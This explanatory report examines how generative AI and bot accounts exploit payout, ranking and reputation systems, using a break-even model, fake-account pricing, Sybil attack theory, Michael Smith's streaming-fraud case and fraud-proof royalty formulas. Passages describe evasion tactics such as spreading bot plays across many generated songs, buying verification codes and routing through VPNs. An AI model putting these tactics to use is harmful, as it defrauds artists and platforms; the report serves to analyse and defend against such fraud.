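# AI-generated content and fake accounts in payout, ranking and reputation systems, and the defenses against them

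## How payout, ranking and reputation systems are exploited

An attention market is a system that turns attention from people or machines into money, rank or trust. Music services pay artists according to plays, and advertisers pay websites according to views. Search engines and app stores order their results partly by clicks and downloads, and online shops show buyers a seller's star rating. In each case a count stands in for something harder to observe, such as whether anybody enjoyed the song. Diaz Ruiz, Ulver and Pamment (2025) write in *The Disinformation Economy* that on large platforms "every engagement has monetary value". That makes counts worth faking, and faking them has become cheap because of generative AI (models that produce text, audio, images or video on request) and bot accounts (accounts that software operates in imitation of a user).

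Attackers target payouts, rankings or reputation. In a payout attack, they take money directly, a fraction of a cent per fake play or view. In a ranking attack, they gain a better position in search results, charts or recommendations, and make money later from the genuine visitors this brings. In a reputation attack, they build up ratings, stars or a long account history that somebody will rely on when they buy, hire or lend. The type of attack affects how much can be undone once a fake is discovered. A music service can withhold royalties on plays it no longer trusts, but a shop cannot undo purchases its customers made because of a false review.

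Fake supply is generated content meant to attract real attention, such as an article written for a search engine or a song that somebody might leave running in the background. It costs almost nothing to make, but it still has to find an audience. Fake demand consists of bot accounts that imitate an audience, and anyone can buy it. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) spent €252 on 37,814 likes, 17,553 comments, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views across seven platforms.

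Bots supply the audience that AI-generated songs lack, and a large catalog of generated songs lets the operator spread the bots' plays thinly enough to be inconspicuous. If bots make 200,000 plays a day across 20 songs, each song gets 10,000 plays, which is odd for an unknown artist. Across 20,000 songs, each gets only ten. The operator also owns the songs and so collects the royalties, which is how the American musician Michael Smith made money from bot-streamed songs.

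### The break-even condition

Suppose that one fake identity earns *r* a day and costs *k* a day to run. On any given day the platform removes it with probability *h*. Setting it up cost *c*, and *F* is the penalty the operator can expect to pay, averaged over the many cases in which nobody pays anything. With a constant *h* the identity lasts 1/*h* days on average, so its expected profit is

(*r* − *k*)/*h* − *c* − *F*

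and the break-even condition is the point at which this equals zero. Take an invented identity with *r* = \$0.50, *k* = \$0.10, *c* = \$5 and *F* = 0. If the platform removes 2% of such identities a day, this one lasts 50 days, brings in \$20 after running costs and leaves a profit of \$15. At 10% a day it lasts ten days, brings in \$4 and loses \$1. The operator breaks even at 8%.

The condition can be rearranged as *r* − *k* = *h*(*c* + *F*), which shows that set-up costs and penalties reduce the attacker's daily margin only in proportion to the removal rate, *h*. If 2% of accounts are removed each day, a \$5 account costs its operator the equivalent of ten cents a day; at 10%, it costs fifty cents. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Beyond Identity Creation*. The longer an identity survives, the more days its one-off creation cost is spread over, so no entry price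 deters an attacker whose identities last long enough.

The formula treats *r* as fixed, which is wrong when identities share a common pot. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives an example in which a reward of 10 is divided by number of identities, three other identities are present, and each new one costs 0.1 to create. A player with one identity nets 2.4, and a player with two nets 3.8. Extending the calculation shows that the gain peaks at about 6.8, with fourteen identities, so the cost limits the attack but doesn't prevent it. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), which studies communities whose members pay one another in tokens, finds that a modest cost per identity is often a sufficient defense, provided honest members can already earn tokens fairly easily. The two results are compatible because the effect of the cost depends on how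 much one more identity brings in.

### Which term each defense changes

The table starts from the invented identity at 2% daily removal, with its profit of \$15, and changes one term at a time.

| Term | Defense | Change | Profit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*, daily chance of removal | Detection | 2% to 4% | \$5.00 |
| *c*, set-up cost | Identity checks, deposits | \$5 to \$10 | \$10.00 |
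| *F*, expected penalty | Lawsuits, prosecution | \$0 to \$5 | \$10.00 |
| *r*, daily revenue | Payout rules | \$0.50 to \$0.25 | \$2.50 |
| *k*, daily running cost | Repeated checks | \$0.10 to \$0.20 | \$10.00 |

Other starting values would give a different order, but detection and payout rules have one advantage whatever the values: they apply every day an identity exists. Some designs change several terms at once. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network in which AI models rank one another's answers for a reward. Newcomers must pass a series of costly tests (*c*). Identities that keep supporting each other earn smaller rewards (*r*) and lose standing when the network detects collusion (*F*). In simulations, groups of two or more colluding identities could not break even, as long as the reward cut was steep and the entry tests cost far more than ordinary operation.

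Evidence for *h* comes from Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, working for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, who traced engagement they had bought to 30,011 accounts in autumn 2025 and checked those accounts again five weeks later. On average across the seven platforms, 50.4% were gone, compared with 13% in 2024. If the risk was constant, *h* was about 2% a day.

That average covers platforms with very different removal rates. TikTok had removed 4% of the accounts, or roughly 0.1% a day, while the Russian network VKontakte had removed 96%, or nearly 9% a day. At those rates, the invented identity would earn more than \$300 on TikTok and lose about 45 cents on VKontakte.

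Removing a fake account does not always remove its engagement. On VKontakte, 70% of the purchased engagement was still in place after four weeks, and on Bluesky all of it was, although Bluesky had removed 55% of the accounts. The formula assumes that revenue stops when an account is removed, but a ranking attack may keep earning revenue unless the platform also deletes the account's likes. A stricter filter also wrongly flags more genuine users or works as fake (false positives).

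### What generative AI changes

The clearest effect is on *k*. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 pays for hundreds of generated videos or thousands of images. They also built a pipeline in which a language model wrote the posts, an image service drew the same invented character each time, and a commercial scheduling tool published the results on every platform in the test. The pipeline ran without human work after set-up, so an operator's labor no longer grows with the number of accounts.

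The effect on *h* is more contested. Older bots could be detected by their repeated phrases, awkward syntax and narrow vocabulary. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) attributes these signs to the templates and small paraphrasing models that operators then used, so they disappear once capable language models are cheap. According to *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), platforms now restrict outside researchers' access to the account data that could replace text as evidence.

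Detectors have therefore moved toward traits that stay the same when the writing improves. For example, *TRACE-Bot* (2026) measures how much a record of an account's actions can be compressed, because repetitive sequences compress more than human ones. It uses signs of AI-written text only as supporting evidence.

Operators of fake accounts have also adapted. The analysis firm Cyabra, which contributed to the NATO centre's study, found newer fake accounts writing relevant comments under the posts of journalists and influencers, whereas older ones mostly boosted each other. The rise in removals of commercial spam bots from 13% to 50.4% shows that detection is still possible despite generative AI, but it is weak evidence that platforms can detect the newer accounts.

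Generated content can raise *r*, because convincing material also earns something from real people. It has less effect on *c*. The NATO centre's team automated registration on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram with ordinary scripts. It bought phone and email verification and, for X and Instagram, usually a CAPTCHA-solving service. *F* depends on finding a person to punish, and hardly at all on AI. Latvia's financial intelligence unit could reliably trace only four of the team's ten cryptocurrency payments to vendors of fake engagement.

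### What an account costs

Most platforms ask new users for a phone number and send it a code. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards or blocks of virtual numbers receive these codes for customers and charge for each one. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index to track this trade. Their paper in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

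According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, the team found seventeen vendors, ranked them by web traffic, and selected a handful of the top ten that publish both prices and stock. A script collects these figures daily for each combination of country and platform, and the average price gives more weight to offers with more stock.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives prices for verifying a fake account in the year to July 2025. The average was \$0.08 in Russia, \$0.10 in the UK, \$0.26 in the US, \$3.24 in Australia and \$4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo-ID rules. Average prices by platform ranged from \$0.08 for Meta, Grindr and Shopify to \$1.02 for WhatsApp. WhatsApp users can see each other's numbers and the countries they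 come from, so buyers often need a local number.

These are list prices, and not every code works. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of the gap came from virtual numbers, which many platforms recognize and block. Ready-made accounts are also cheap. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found average prices from 0.8 euro cents on Instagram to 71.5 cents on VKontakte.

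All this makes the hypothetical \$5 account price seem high. If the account instead cost only the US verification price, the identity that lost \$1 at 10% daily removal would make \$3.74.

Even the price of a code can overstate what an attacker pays, because one SIM card can verify several accounts. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) used published prices from 2013–14 for Google accounts. A code for one account cost 14 cents. A SIM card, which they assumed verified five accounts, cost 14 to 42 cents. After adding about half a cent per account for an email address and a solved puzzle, they found that pricing each account separately overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. With the Cambridge index's newer code prices, the factor is 1.18 to 4.32.

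At the higher SIM price, raising the price of a code by one cent costs an honest user one cent but costs the attacker nothing, because the attacker is buying SIM cards. Limiting each phone number to three accounts removes the attacker's saving entirely without changing the cost of a single account, but it inconveniences people who have good reason to keep several accounts on one phone.

Stricter identity checks cost more to pass. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Web fraud enters a new age*, reported that dark-web marketplaces sell complete synthetic identities, good enough to pass financial firms' know-your-customer checks, from \$200. At 40 cents a day, the hypothetical bot would need 500 days to earn that back, but a fraudster with a more lucrative target would need less time.

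### The Sybil attack

If a platform could tell which identities belong to the same party, it would not need to charge for them. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to pose as many parties. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, introduced the term and proved that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

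A participant in a network can learn about strangers from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from other participants. Without a trusted agency, two identities can pass a test of whether they are separate parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. But the puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with a thousand times that member's computing power can pass as a thousand members. And if the network tests newcomers one after another instead of all at once, a single machine can pass the test for any number of identities.

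Requiring existing members to vouch for new ones does not prevent false identities. If a network admits anyone whom ten members endorse, an attacker with ten identities inside can endorse any number of new ones. Reputation systems that treat all accounts alike have the same weakness. Even an attacker with no more power than the weakest member can gain false identities if honest members run their tests at different times, because it can show each group of ten a different identity. In a network with a thousand honest members, it can gain a hundred false identities this way.

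Preventing all this would require everyone to have nearly equal resources, tests to run simultaneously across the whole network, and each newcomer to have more endorsements than there are bad members. Douceur argued that no large system can meet these conditions, even though his model favored the defender by assuming that messages always arrive and nobody can jam the network.

Spotify and Amazon are central authorities over their own accounts, so the theorem does not mean they must fail. But they are not authorities on who is a distinct person, so they rely on another organization's records, usually a phone company's. Douceur warned about this kind of reliance, because the outside mechanism can change for reasons unrelated to the system that depends on it. Phone companies issue numbers to sell phone service, and a number does not prove that its holder is a separate person. A verification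 code costs ten cents, so requiring one adds only a small fee to each fake account.

Some recent work tries to come closer to meeting the unrealistic conditions. Maleki and colleagues propose a scheme in which every identity must complete a new computation in each period, by a shared deadline. The computation is a verifiable delay function, a chain of steps that extra processors cannot speed up and whose result anyone can check quickly. Ordinary processors differ in speed on it by a factor of only 2 to 8, whereas specialized hardware can outperform an honest participant's device on conventional puzzles by a factor of a thousand to ten million. In their measurements, one processor core could keep only one identity active per period, compared with about 80,000 when each identity only had to send a signed message. This limits how many identities an attacker can run at once, which makes it harder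 to take over a vote or a committee. It has little effect on the break-even condition, because the computation costs less than a cent per identity per month at current cloud prices.

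## Michael Smith's bot-streamed songs

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, was the first person to face US criminal charges for AI-assisted streaming fraud. From 2017 to 2024 he paid for thousands of accounts on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, ran software that played his songs on them, and collected the royalties. Most of the public detail comes from the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), in which prosecutors quote his emails at length.

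### Accounts and songs

Smith bought email addresses in bulk, many under invented names, and paid people in the United States and abroad to use them to register streaming accounts. He usually chose family plans, which cost less per user than individual ones. In May 2017 he told a helper to invent names and addresses that matched within each family, and to make every member over 18. Many plans charged to one card would have looked suspicious, so he got corporate debit cards from a Manhattan company and told it that dozens of his invented people were employees. From about 2020 to 2023 he loaded \$1.3 million of his royalties onto these cards.

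Smith ran the accounts on rented cloud computers, several to a machine, with each account playing music in its own browser tab. Small scripts kept the music going. He connected through virtual private networks so that the accounts did not all seem to come from his house.

Songs were harder to get than accounts. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," Smith wrote in May 2019, and he owned only a small catalog. He had tried using a music publicist's catalog and had offered to run his bots for other musicians in return for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither brought in enough songs.

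In 2018 Smith turned to the chief executive of an AI music company and a music promoter, neither of whom prosecutors named. They tested the bots on generated songs that October. In a February 2019 contract, the company agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month, which Smith would own outright. He would pay \$2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. At the minimum payment, each song cost between 20 cents and \$2. The executive called the product "instant music". The files arrived named with random strings of letters and numbers, and Smith gave the songs randomly generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Baseball".

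Smith eventually had hundreds of thousands of these songs. Spread across 100,000 songs, the 661,440 plays a day that he estimated in 2017 come to fewer than seven per song, which looks harmless. Prosecutors mistakenly wrote in the indictment that a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would come to only a couple of plays each. With 50,000 songs, it would be 20,000 each.

Smith was already running the fraud before he had any generated songs, so AI did not make it possible. But AI let him lower *h*, the daily chance of removal in the break-even condition, for a dollar or two per song.

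### What the accounts earned

On October 20, 2017, Smith emailed himself an estimate of his income. He had 52 cloud accounts, each running 20 bot accounts, and each bot account could play about 636 songs a day. He assumed an average royalty of half a cent per stream.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 52 cloud accounts × 20 | 1,040 bot accounts |
| 1,040 accounts × 636 plays | 661,440 plays a day |
| 661,440 plays × half a cent | \$3,307.20 a day |
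| 30 days | \$99,216 a month |
| 365 days | \$1,207,128 a year |

At 636 songs a day, an account playing one song at a time had to start a new one every two minutes and 16 seconds, day and night. Each account would have brought in \$3.18 a day, six times as much as the invented identity in the earlier example.

The rate of half a cent a play was probably too high for the later years. In February 2024 Smith boasted of more than 4 billion streams and \$12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play. At that rate an account making 636 plays a day earned \$1.91. His partners took about a fifth of this, since he wrote in June 2019 that the executive and the promoter were each getting 10%. The \$1.3 million for debit cards, if it paid for only 1,040 accounts over four years, came to 86 cents per account per day. After these two expenses, each account made 67 cents a day, before the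 cost of cloud computers and helpers. With the \$5 set-up cost from the earlier example, he would have broken even if the services had removed 13% of his accounts every day. VKontakte, the strictest network in the NATO centre's test, removed nearly 9% a day.

Published totals for the scheme differ because they measure different things. The \$12 million is Smith's own boast and may include royalties he never received. Prosecutors alleged in a 2024 indictment that he obtained more than \$10 million, and both sides later accepted a forfeiture of \$8,091,843.64 in his plea deal, as reported in Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*.

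The account numbers differ partly because the operation grew. The 1,040 accounts date from October 2017. Prosecutors also mentioned, without giving dates, "over a thousand" accounts in simultaneous use at the height of the scheme and as many as 10,000 active "at certain points". *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) gives 10,000 as the number of accounts in use at a time.

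Plays from 2023 point to a much larger operation than the one in the email. According to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026), the bots produced 80.9 million plays in a single month. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) identifies these as plays on YouTube Music family plans in April 2023, when Taylor Swift's entire catalog drew 9.3 million on the same plans. Smith's total averages 2.7 million plays a day, which would take about 4,240 accounts on one service at 636 plays per account. The 661,440 plays a day were therefore not the operation's peak, although Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* describes them that way.

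### Who noticed, and what they did

Independent musicians reach streaming services through distributors, which deliver their songs and pass on the royalties. In March 2018, Smith's Manhattan distributor warned him that one of his songs fit the usual pattern of streaming abuse. He denied intending fraud and asked it to release the song anyway. In October, the distributor told him that several stores had reported abuse and that it planned to remove all his releases. Smith replied that this was "absolutely wrong and crazy" and asked how to appeal.

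He was also changing his method, telling two partners on October 4 that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams" to avoid attention. Novaknown argues that he learned this from the distributor's warning, but the order of events is uncertain because prosecutors dated the second warning only to about October. An email from December clearly shows that he wanted many songs quickly to get around the anti-fraud policies that companies were now using.

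In March 2019 one of the streaming services told another of Smith's distributors that it believed he had committed streaming fraud. The service had taken down two of his albums and, according to Smith, withheld his money. He demanded proof and asked for the albums to be restored. By then the AI company was sending him thousands of songs a week, which he released under invented artists' names, so two albums were a small loss.

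The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that collects certain songwriting royalties from US streaming services, stopped paying Smith in March and April 2023. It asked how he could write and record so much music so quickly. His representatives answered that he was the human author of all of it and that ordinary promotion companies had brought in the listeners. That April, his bots made the 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music.

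The MLC handled only part of Smith's royalties. Each play earns a recording royalty, which the service pays through the distributor, and songwriting royalties, some of which go through the MLC and some through performing rights organizations. Smith claimed both the recordings and the songs, so he could lose the MLC's payments and still collect the rest. Prosecutors did not describe any other payer halting his royalties in 2023. According to Novaknown, the services kept paying until his arrest in September 2024.

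After Smith's guilty plea, the MLC stated that it had "identified the fraud early" and protected songwriters' money. It acted more than a year before the arrest, but six years after the bots started and five years after the first distributor's warning. The MLC was well placed to detect the scheme because, although Smith could divide the plays among thousands of invented artists, somebody had to claim the songwriting royalties on all those songs, and the volume he claimed was implausible for one person.

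The MLC also had a stronger reason to look for fake plays than most of the others involved. Its job is to pay the right songwriters, and federal rules exclude manipulated plays from the royalties it distributes. The streaming services banned manipulation, and at least one acted on it, but the fake plays they missed cost them little because they generally owe a set percentage of their revenue however the plays are divided. Smith's subscriptions even brought them revenue. A distributor that expelled him lost a customer, and the AI company earned more when the bots played more.

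Other musicians bore the loss, because each fake play took a share of a common royalty pool. The shared pool also made it possible to profit from the fraud. CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* explains that royalties under such rules can exceed the price of the subscriptions until somebody catches the fraudster. Each musician lost very little. If a million artists had shared the \$8.09 million loss equally, each would have lost about \$8 over seven years. None of them could inspect the accounts responsible. Smith's lawyers also argued that the losses were small, calling them "a drop in an ocean".

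### Plea and sentence

Prosecutors had charged Smith with wire fraud, wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy, each of which carried a maximum of 20 years in prison. On March 19, 2026, he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carried a maximum of five years, Music Business Worldwide reported. On October 6, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

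Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months, according to Novaknown. The defense wanted no prison time, arguing that no individual musician had suffered meaningful harm and that major labels and publishers had used artificial streaming too. Judge Koeltl answered that "the victims are the artists". He called the fraud "extremely serious" and stressed how long it had lasted (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). The prosecutor also pointed to Smith's lies when streaming services questioned him. Smith told the court that he had broken the law and lied, and that he hoped to repay the money by working in audio production.

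A Danish court had already sentenced a man to 18 months in prison in March 2024 for data fraud and copyright infringement. He had used bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks, far fewer than Smith's hundreds of thousands. In February 2025, the Western High Court of Denmark raised the sentence to 24 months because it found more extensive fraud than the first court had. This was six months more than Smith received, although the two men faced different charges under different laws.

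### Deterrence

The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told Koeltl that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" encourages people to manipulate streams. Smith's lawyers replied that the publicity around his conviction was already a deterrent. One case cannot settle this disagreement, because the expected penalty (*F* in the break-even condition) depends on the chance of conviction as well as the punishment, and nobody knows how many people run similar schemes undetected.

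Forfeiture alone is a weak deterrent, even when the court recovers every dollar. If each operator makes \$8 million and one in ten is caught and has to return it all, the average operator still keeps \$7.2 million. Any further deterrence has to come from prison. If courts convict one operator in a hundred, an 18-month sentence works out to an expected five and a half days in prison per operator. The 46 months that prosecutors wanted would raise that to two weeks, while convicting one in ten at the existing sentence would raise it to 55 days.

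Smith was also easier to prosecute than many operators would be. He lived in the United States, moved the money through a US bank, signed a contract for the songs and described his methods in email. Someone running the same bots from a country that does not cooperate with US prosecutors has less reason to fear a similar sentence. The emails prosecutors quoted are mostly about takedowns and filters, which suggests Smith worried more about losing his songs and accounts than about prison. But prosecutors chose those emails to prove concealment, so the emails may not show everything that worried him.

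An earlier American case suggests that criminal charges may not deter even the person charged. TorrentFreak's *U.S. Seeks 70-Month Prison Sentence for YouTube Content ID Scammer* describes how Jose Teran took royalties from about 50,000 song titles over nearly five years, causing losses of more than \$23 million. Prosecutors asked for a 70-month sentence to deter others. According to their sentencing recommendation, Teran kept collecting fraudulent royalties after his indictment.

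## Royalty rules that make fake listeners unprofitable

Each of Michael Smith's bot accounts took more out of the royalty pool than its subscription put in. Some formulas for dividing subscribers' money make this impossible, even if the streaming service never finds the bots. In *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025) worked out which formulas do this.

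### Two ways to divide the money

In their model, *n* users each pay a fee of 1 for unlimited listening. The service passes a share *α* of the money to artists and keeps the rest. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025) cites an estimate of 65–70% for this share. A payment rule turns the record of who played what into a payment for each artist. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of times user *i* played artist *j*, and *W*ᵢ is the total number of plays by user *i*, the pro-rata rule is

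payment to *j* = *αn* × (Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ *W*ᵢ)

All the money goes into one pool, and an artist with 1% of all plays gets 1% of it. According to the court documents in Smith's case, the major services use this rule. The user-centric rule is

payment to *j* = *α* × Σᵢ (*w*ᵢⱼ / *W*ᵢ)

Here the service divides each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber played.

Suppose *α* is 0.7 and four real users each pay a fee of 1 and play 100 songs. Their artists share 2.80. An operator then pays the same fee for one bot account, which plays the operator's own songs 600 times. Under the pro-rata rule, the pool grows to 3.50, and the operator's songs earn 2.10 because they have 60% of all plays. The operator makes a profit of 1.10, while the real artists' income falls by half, to 1.40. Under the user-centric rule, the operator's songs can earn only the 0.70 paid out from the bot's fee,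 so the operator loses 0.30 and the real artists still get 2.80.

Smith's estimate of 636 plays a day at half a cent each comes to about \$95 a month per account, almost nine times the price of a \$10.99 monthly subscription. Even at the 0.3 cents a play implied by his later boast, each account would have earned \$57 a month. Under a user-centric rule with *α* at two-thirds, an account with that subscription could have earned at most \$7.33, losing \$3.66 a month before any other costs. Cheaper family plans wouldn't have helped, because the maximum payout falls with the subscription price.

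In the break-even condition, the daily running cost, *k*, includes the subscription. The user-centric rule keeps the daily revenue, *r*, below *k*, so the account loses money every day, however long the service takes to remove it.

### Three kinds of manipulation

Ghosh and colleagues considered only rules that treat all users alike and all artists alike, because a service cannot reliably tell which are fake. They defined three kinds of resistance to manipulation.

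A rule is fraud-proof if adding fake users never raises the income of any group of artists by more than those users' fees. Checking one fake user at a time is enough, because a series of additions can't be profitable unless at least one of them is.

Bribery-proofness applies the same condition to existing users. If *k* of them change what they play, no group of artists may gain more than *k*. This covers streaming farms, whose operators pay for other people's subscriptions in return for plays. The condition matters most where sign-up checks make new fake accounts hard to create.

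Sybil-proofness concerns fake artists. Under a Sybil-proof rule, artists cannot gain by splitting into several identities or merging with others, provided each user plays the group as often as before. A stronger version requires the group's income to stay the same even if plays move between users, as long as the totals do not change.

| Property | Pro-rata | User-centric | Equal split | ScaledUserProp |
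|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud-proof | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bribery-proof | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sybil-proof | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strongly Sybil-proof | Yes | No | No | No |

The user-centric rule is fraud-proof because a new user adds *α* to the artists' total without reducing what any artist already receives, so nobody can gain more than *α*. The equal-split rule, which divides each user's money equally among the artists that user played at least once, is fraud-proof for the same reason, but it rewards artists for using false names. If a listener plays two artists, each gets half. If one of them splits into two identities and the listener plays both, that artist gets two-thirds.

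Pro-rata is the only rule that is strongly Sybil-proof. If payments may depend only on total plays, and splitting an artist in two must not change the combined payment, then payments have to be proportional to plays. Since pro-rata is not fraud-proof, no rule is both strongly Sybil-proof and fraud-proof. To make fake listeners lose money, a service has to look at who made the plays.

Doing so has a drawback, which is that an artist can earn less when the same number of plays comes from more listeners. Suppose one listener plays artist A once and artist B twice, while another plays only A, nine times. Under the user-centric rule, B earns two-thirds of *α*. If B instead got one play from each listener, B would earn half of *α* from the first and a tenth from the second, or three-fifths in all.

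### Searching for fraud under pro-rata

A service could keep pro-rata and look for artists who profit suspiciously. Ghosh and colleagues defined a group's potentially suspicious profit as the largest amount by which any set of users raises the group's income beyond the fees those users pay. If this figure is high, somebody could have made money by inventing those users. The service would search for a group of at most *k* artists whose figure exceeds a threshold. Checking artists one at a time would miss an operator who spreads plays over many names, and with no limit on group size the search would flag real artists with devoted fans.

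This search is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the amount of data. The researchers proved this by showing that a fast method would also solve a hard problem about networks. The problem is to find a large set of points on the left side of a network whose links all lead to a few points on the right. If the left-hand points are users, the right-hand points are artists and the links are plays, the task is to find many accounts whose plays all go to a few artists.

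The proof concerns the hardest possible cases and uses only play counts. A real service can also examine payment cards, network addresses and listening times. The MLC became suspicious of Smith because he claimed to have written too many songs.

### ScaledUserProp

Ghosh and colleagues also proposed a rule of their own, ScaledUserProp, which comes closer to equal pay for every play than the user-centric rule does:

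payment to *j* = Σᵢ min(*γW*ᵢ, 1) × *w*ᵢⱼ / *W*ᵢ

The service sets a price per play, *γ*, so that artists receive *αn* in total. Each play sends *γ* to the artist until the listener's fee is used up. After that, more plays only divide the same fee into smaller pieces. The service therefore keeps a larger part of light listeners' fees and nothing from the heaviest listeners.

In the earlier example, *γ* is 0.00625. Each real user's 100 plays send 0.625 to artists, and the bot's 600 plays use up its whole fee of 1. The real artists get 2.50, compared with 1.40 under pro-rata and 2.80 under the user-centric rule. The operator gets exactly the fee back, so the only loss is the cost of creating and running the account. This margin of safety is thinner than under the user-centric rule. The result also assumes that everyone pays the same fee, so an operator on discounted family plans might still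 profit.

The rule amounts to pro-rata with a cap on how many of each user's plays count. In the example, the cap is 160 plays, the number worth exactly one fee. If no user plays more than 1/*α* times the average, the cap affects nobody and the rule is ordinary pro-rata. If *α* is 1, it is the user-centric rule.

The tests compared how much artists earned per play, using the listening histories of about 583,000 people, with 27 billion plays of 439,000 artists, and simulated data with 10,000 users and 1,000 artists. On the real data, ScaledUserProp had the smallest gap between the best- and worst-paid artists of the three fraud-proof rules, especially when *α* was well below 1. The gap narrowed mostly because the top 100 artists earned less, and the bottom 100 gained only gradually as *α* fell. Equal split had the largest gap. Artists with high pay per play tended to have occasional listeners,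 and those with low pay tended to have avid ones.

The gaps were much smaller on the simulated data, and the user-centric and equal-split rules gave nearly identical results. The simulation assigned artists to listeners at random, so no artist had a particularly avid or casual audience.

These tests measured fairness, while the evidence for fraud resistance comes from the proofs. Pro-rata pays the same for every play by definition, so it would always score best on this measure. Ghosh and colleagues proved that fairness and fraud resistance unavoidably conflict, because a rule that always keeps the ratio between the best- and worst-paid plays within some fixed limit cannot be fraud-proof.

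### The defense of pro-rata

Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, accepts that the user-centric rule is immune to fake subscribers and that pro-rata fails the fraud-proofness test, but argues that the test is too strict because it sets no limit on how many plays a fake account can make. In practice, services detect and remove large volumes of suspicious plays.

In Yu's model, artists decide how many fake users to buy. Each costs *δ*, which is more than the subscription fee of 1, and can make up to *m* times as many plays as an average user without detection. Yu defines the fraud premium, *ξ*, as (*δ* − *α*)/*α*. It is the net cost of a fake user to artists as a whole, relative to the money that user adds to the pool. If *d* is the smallest artist's share of real plays, every artist does best by staying honest, whatever the others do, when

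*m* ≤ 1 + *ξ*/(1 − *d*)

On a large service, *d* is close to zero, and the condition simplifies to *m* ≤ *δ*/*α*. A fake user costs *δ* and draws about *αm* from the pool, so fraud is profitable only if *αm* exceeds *δ*. With *α* at two-thirds and *δ* at 1.2, fake accounts are unprofitable as long as the service catches any that play more than 1.8 times the average.

When *m* is above the threshold, some artists cheat, and there is exactly one equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no artist could gain by changing only their own choice. In it, the artists with the fewest real plays buy enough fake ones to bring them all up to the same total. Each extra fake play lowers the value of every play, until buying more is no longer profitable. Total plays therefore cannot exceed (*m* − 1)/*ξ* times the number of real plays. With the same costs and *m* at 5, the limit is five times the number of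 real plays, or four fake plays for each real one.

Yu also finds that fraud can make payouts fairer, in the sense that the lowest-paid artist gets more. But in the fraudulent equilibrium that artist is one of the cheaters, and an equally obscure musician who refused to buy plays would be worse off than before.

The arithmetic in the two papers agrees, but their assumptions differ. Ghosh and colleagues assume that a fake account can make any number of plays and costs no more than its fee, and they require that it never be profitable. Yu assumes that detection limits the plays and that fraud costs more than the fee, and requires only that total fraud stay bounded. Much therefore depends on how large *m* is on real services.

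Smith's case suggests that *m* was about 32, since each of his accounts made about 19,000 plays a month and the French service Deezer gives its average as 600. Pro-rata would have been safe from such accounts only if each had cost 21 times the subscription fee. With *δ* at 1.2, the upper limit on fraud would be more than 37 fake plays for each real one. Actual fraud should be lower because not every obscure artist buys bots, but a limit that high offers little reassurance. Services may catch such accounts more often now than they did in 2017.

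As a compromise, Yu proposes that services pay part of the money pro-rata and the rest by the user-centric rule. The more fake plays escape detection, the smaller the pro-rata part has to be. In the example with *m* at 5, it can be at most 20%. At Smith's volume, the limit would be below 3%.

There are also arguments for pro-rata that are unrelated to fraud. *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026) examines how payments should respond when an artist's or a user's plays increase. Its results favor pro-rata, whereas earlier studies of this kind favored the user-centric rule.

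### What services have adopted

In April 2021, SoundCloud introduced a user-centric rule called fan-powered royalties (SoundCloud, 2021). It covered the nearly 100,000 independent artists who earned money directly through the service. SoundCloud still advertises the rule to musicians.

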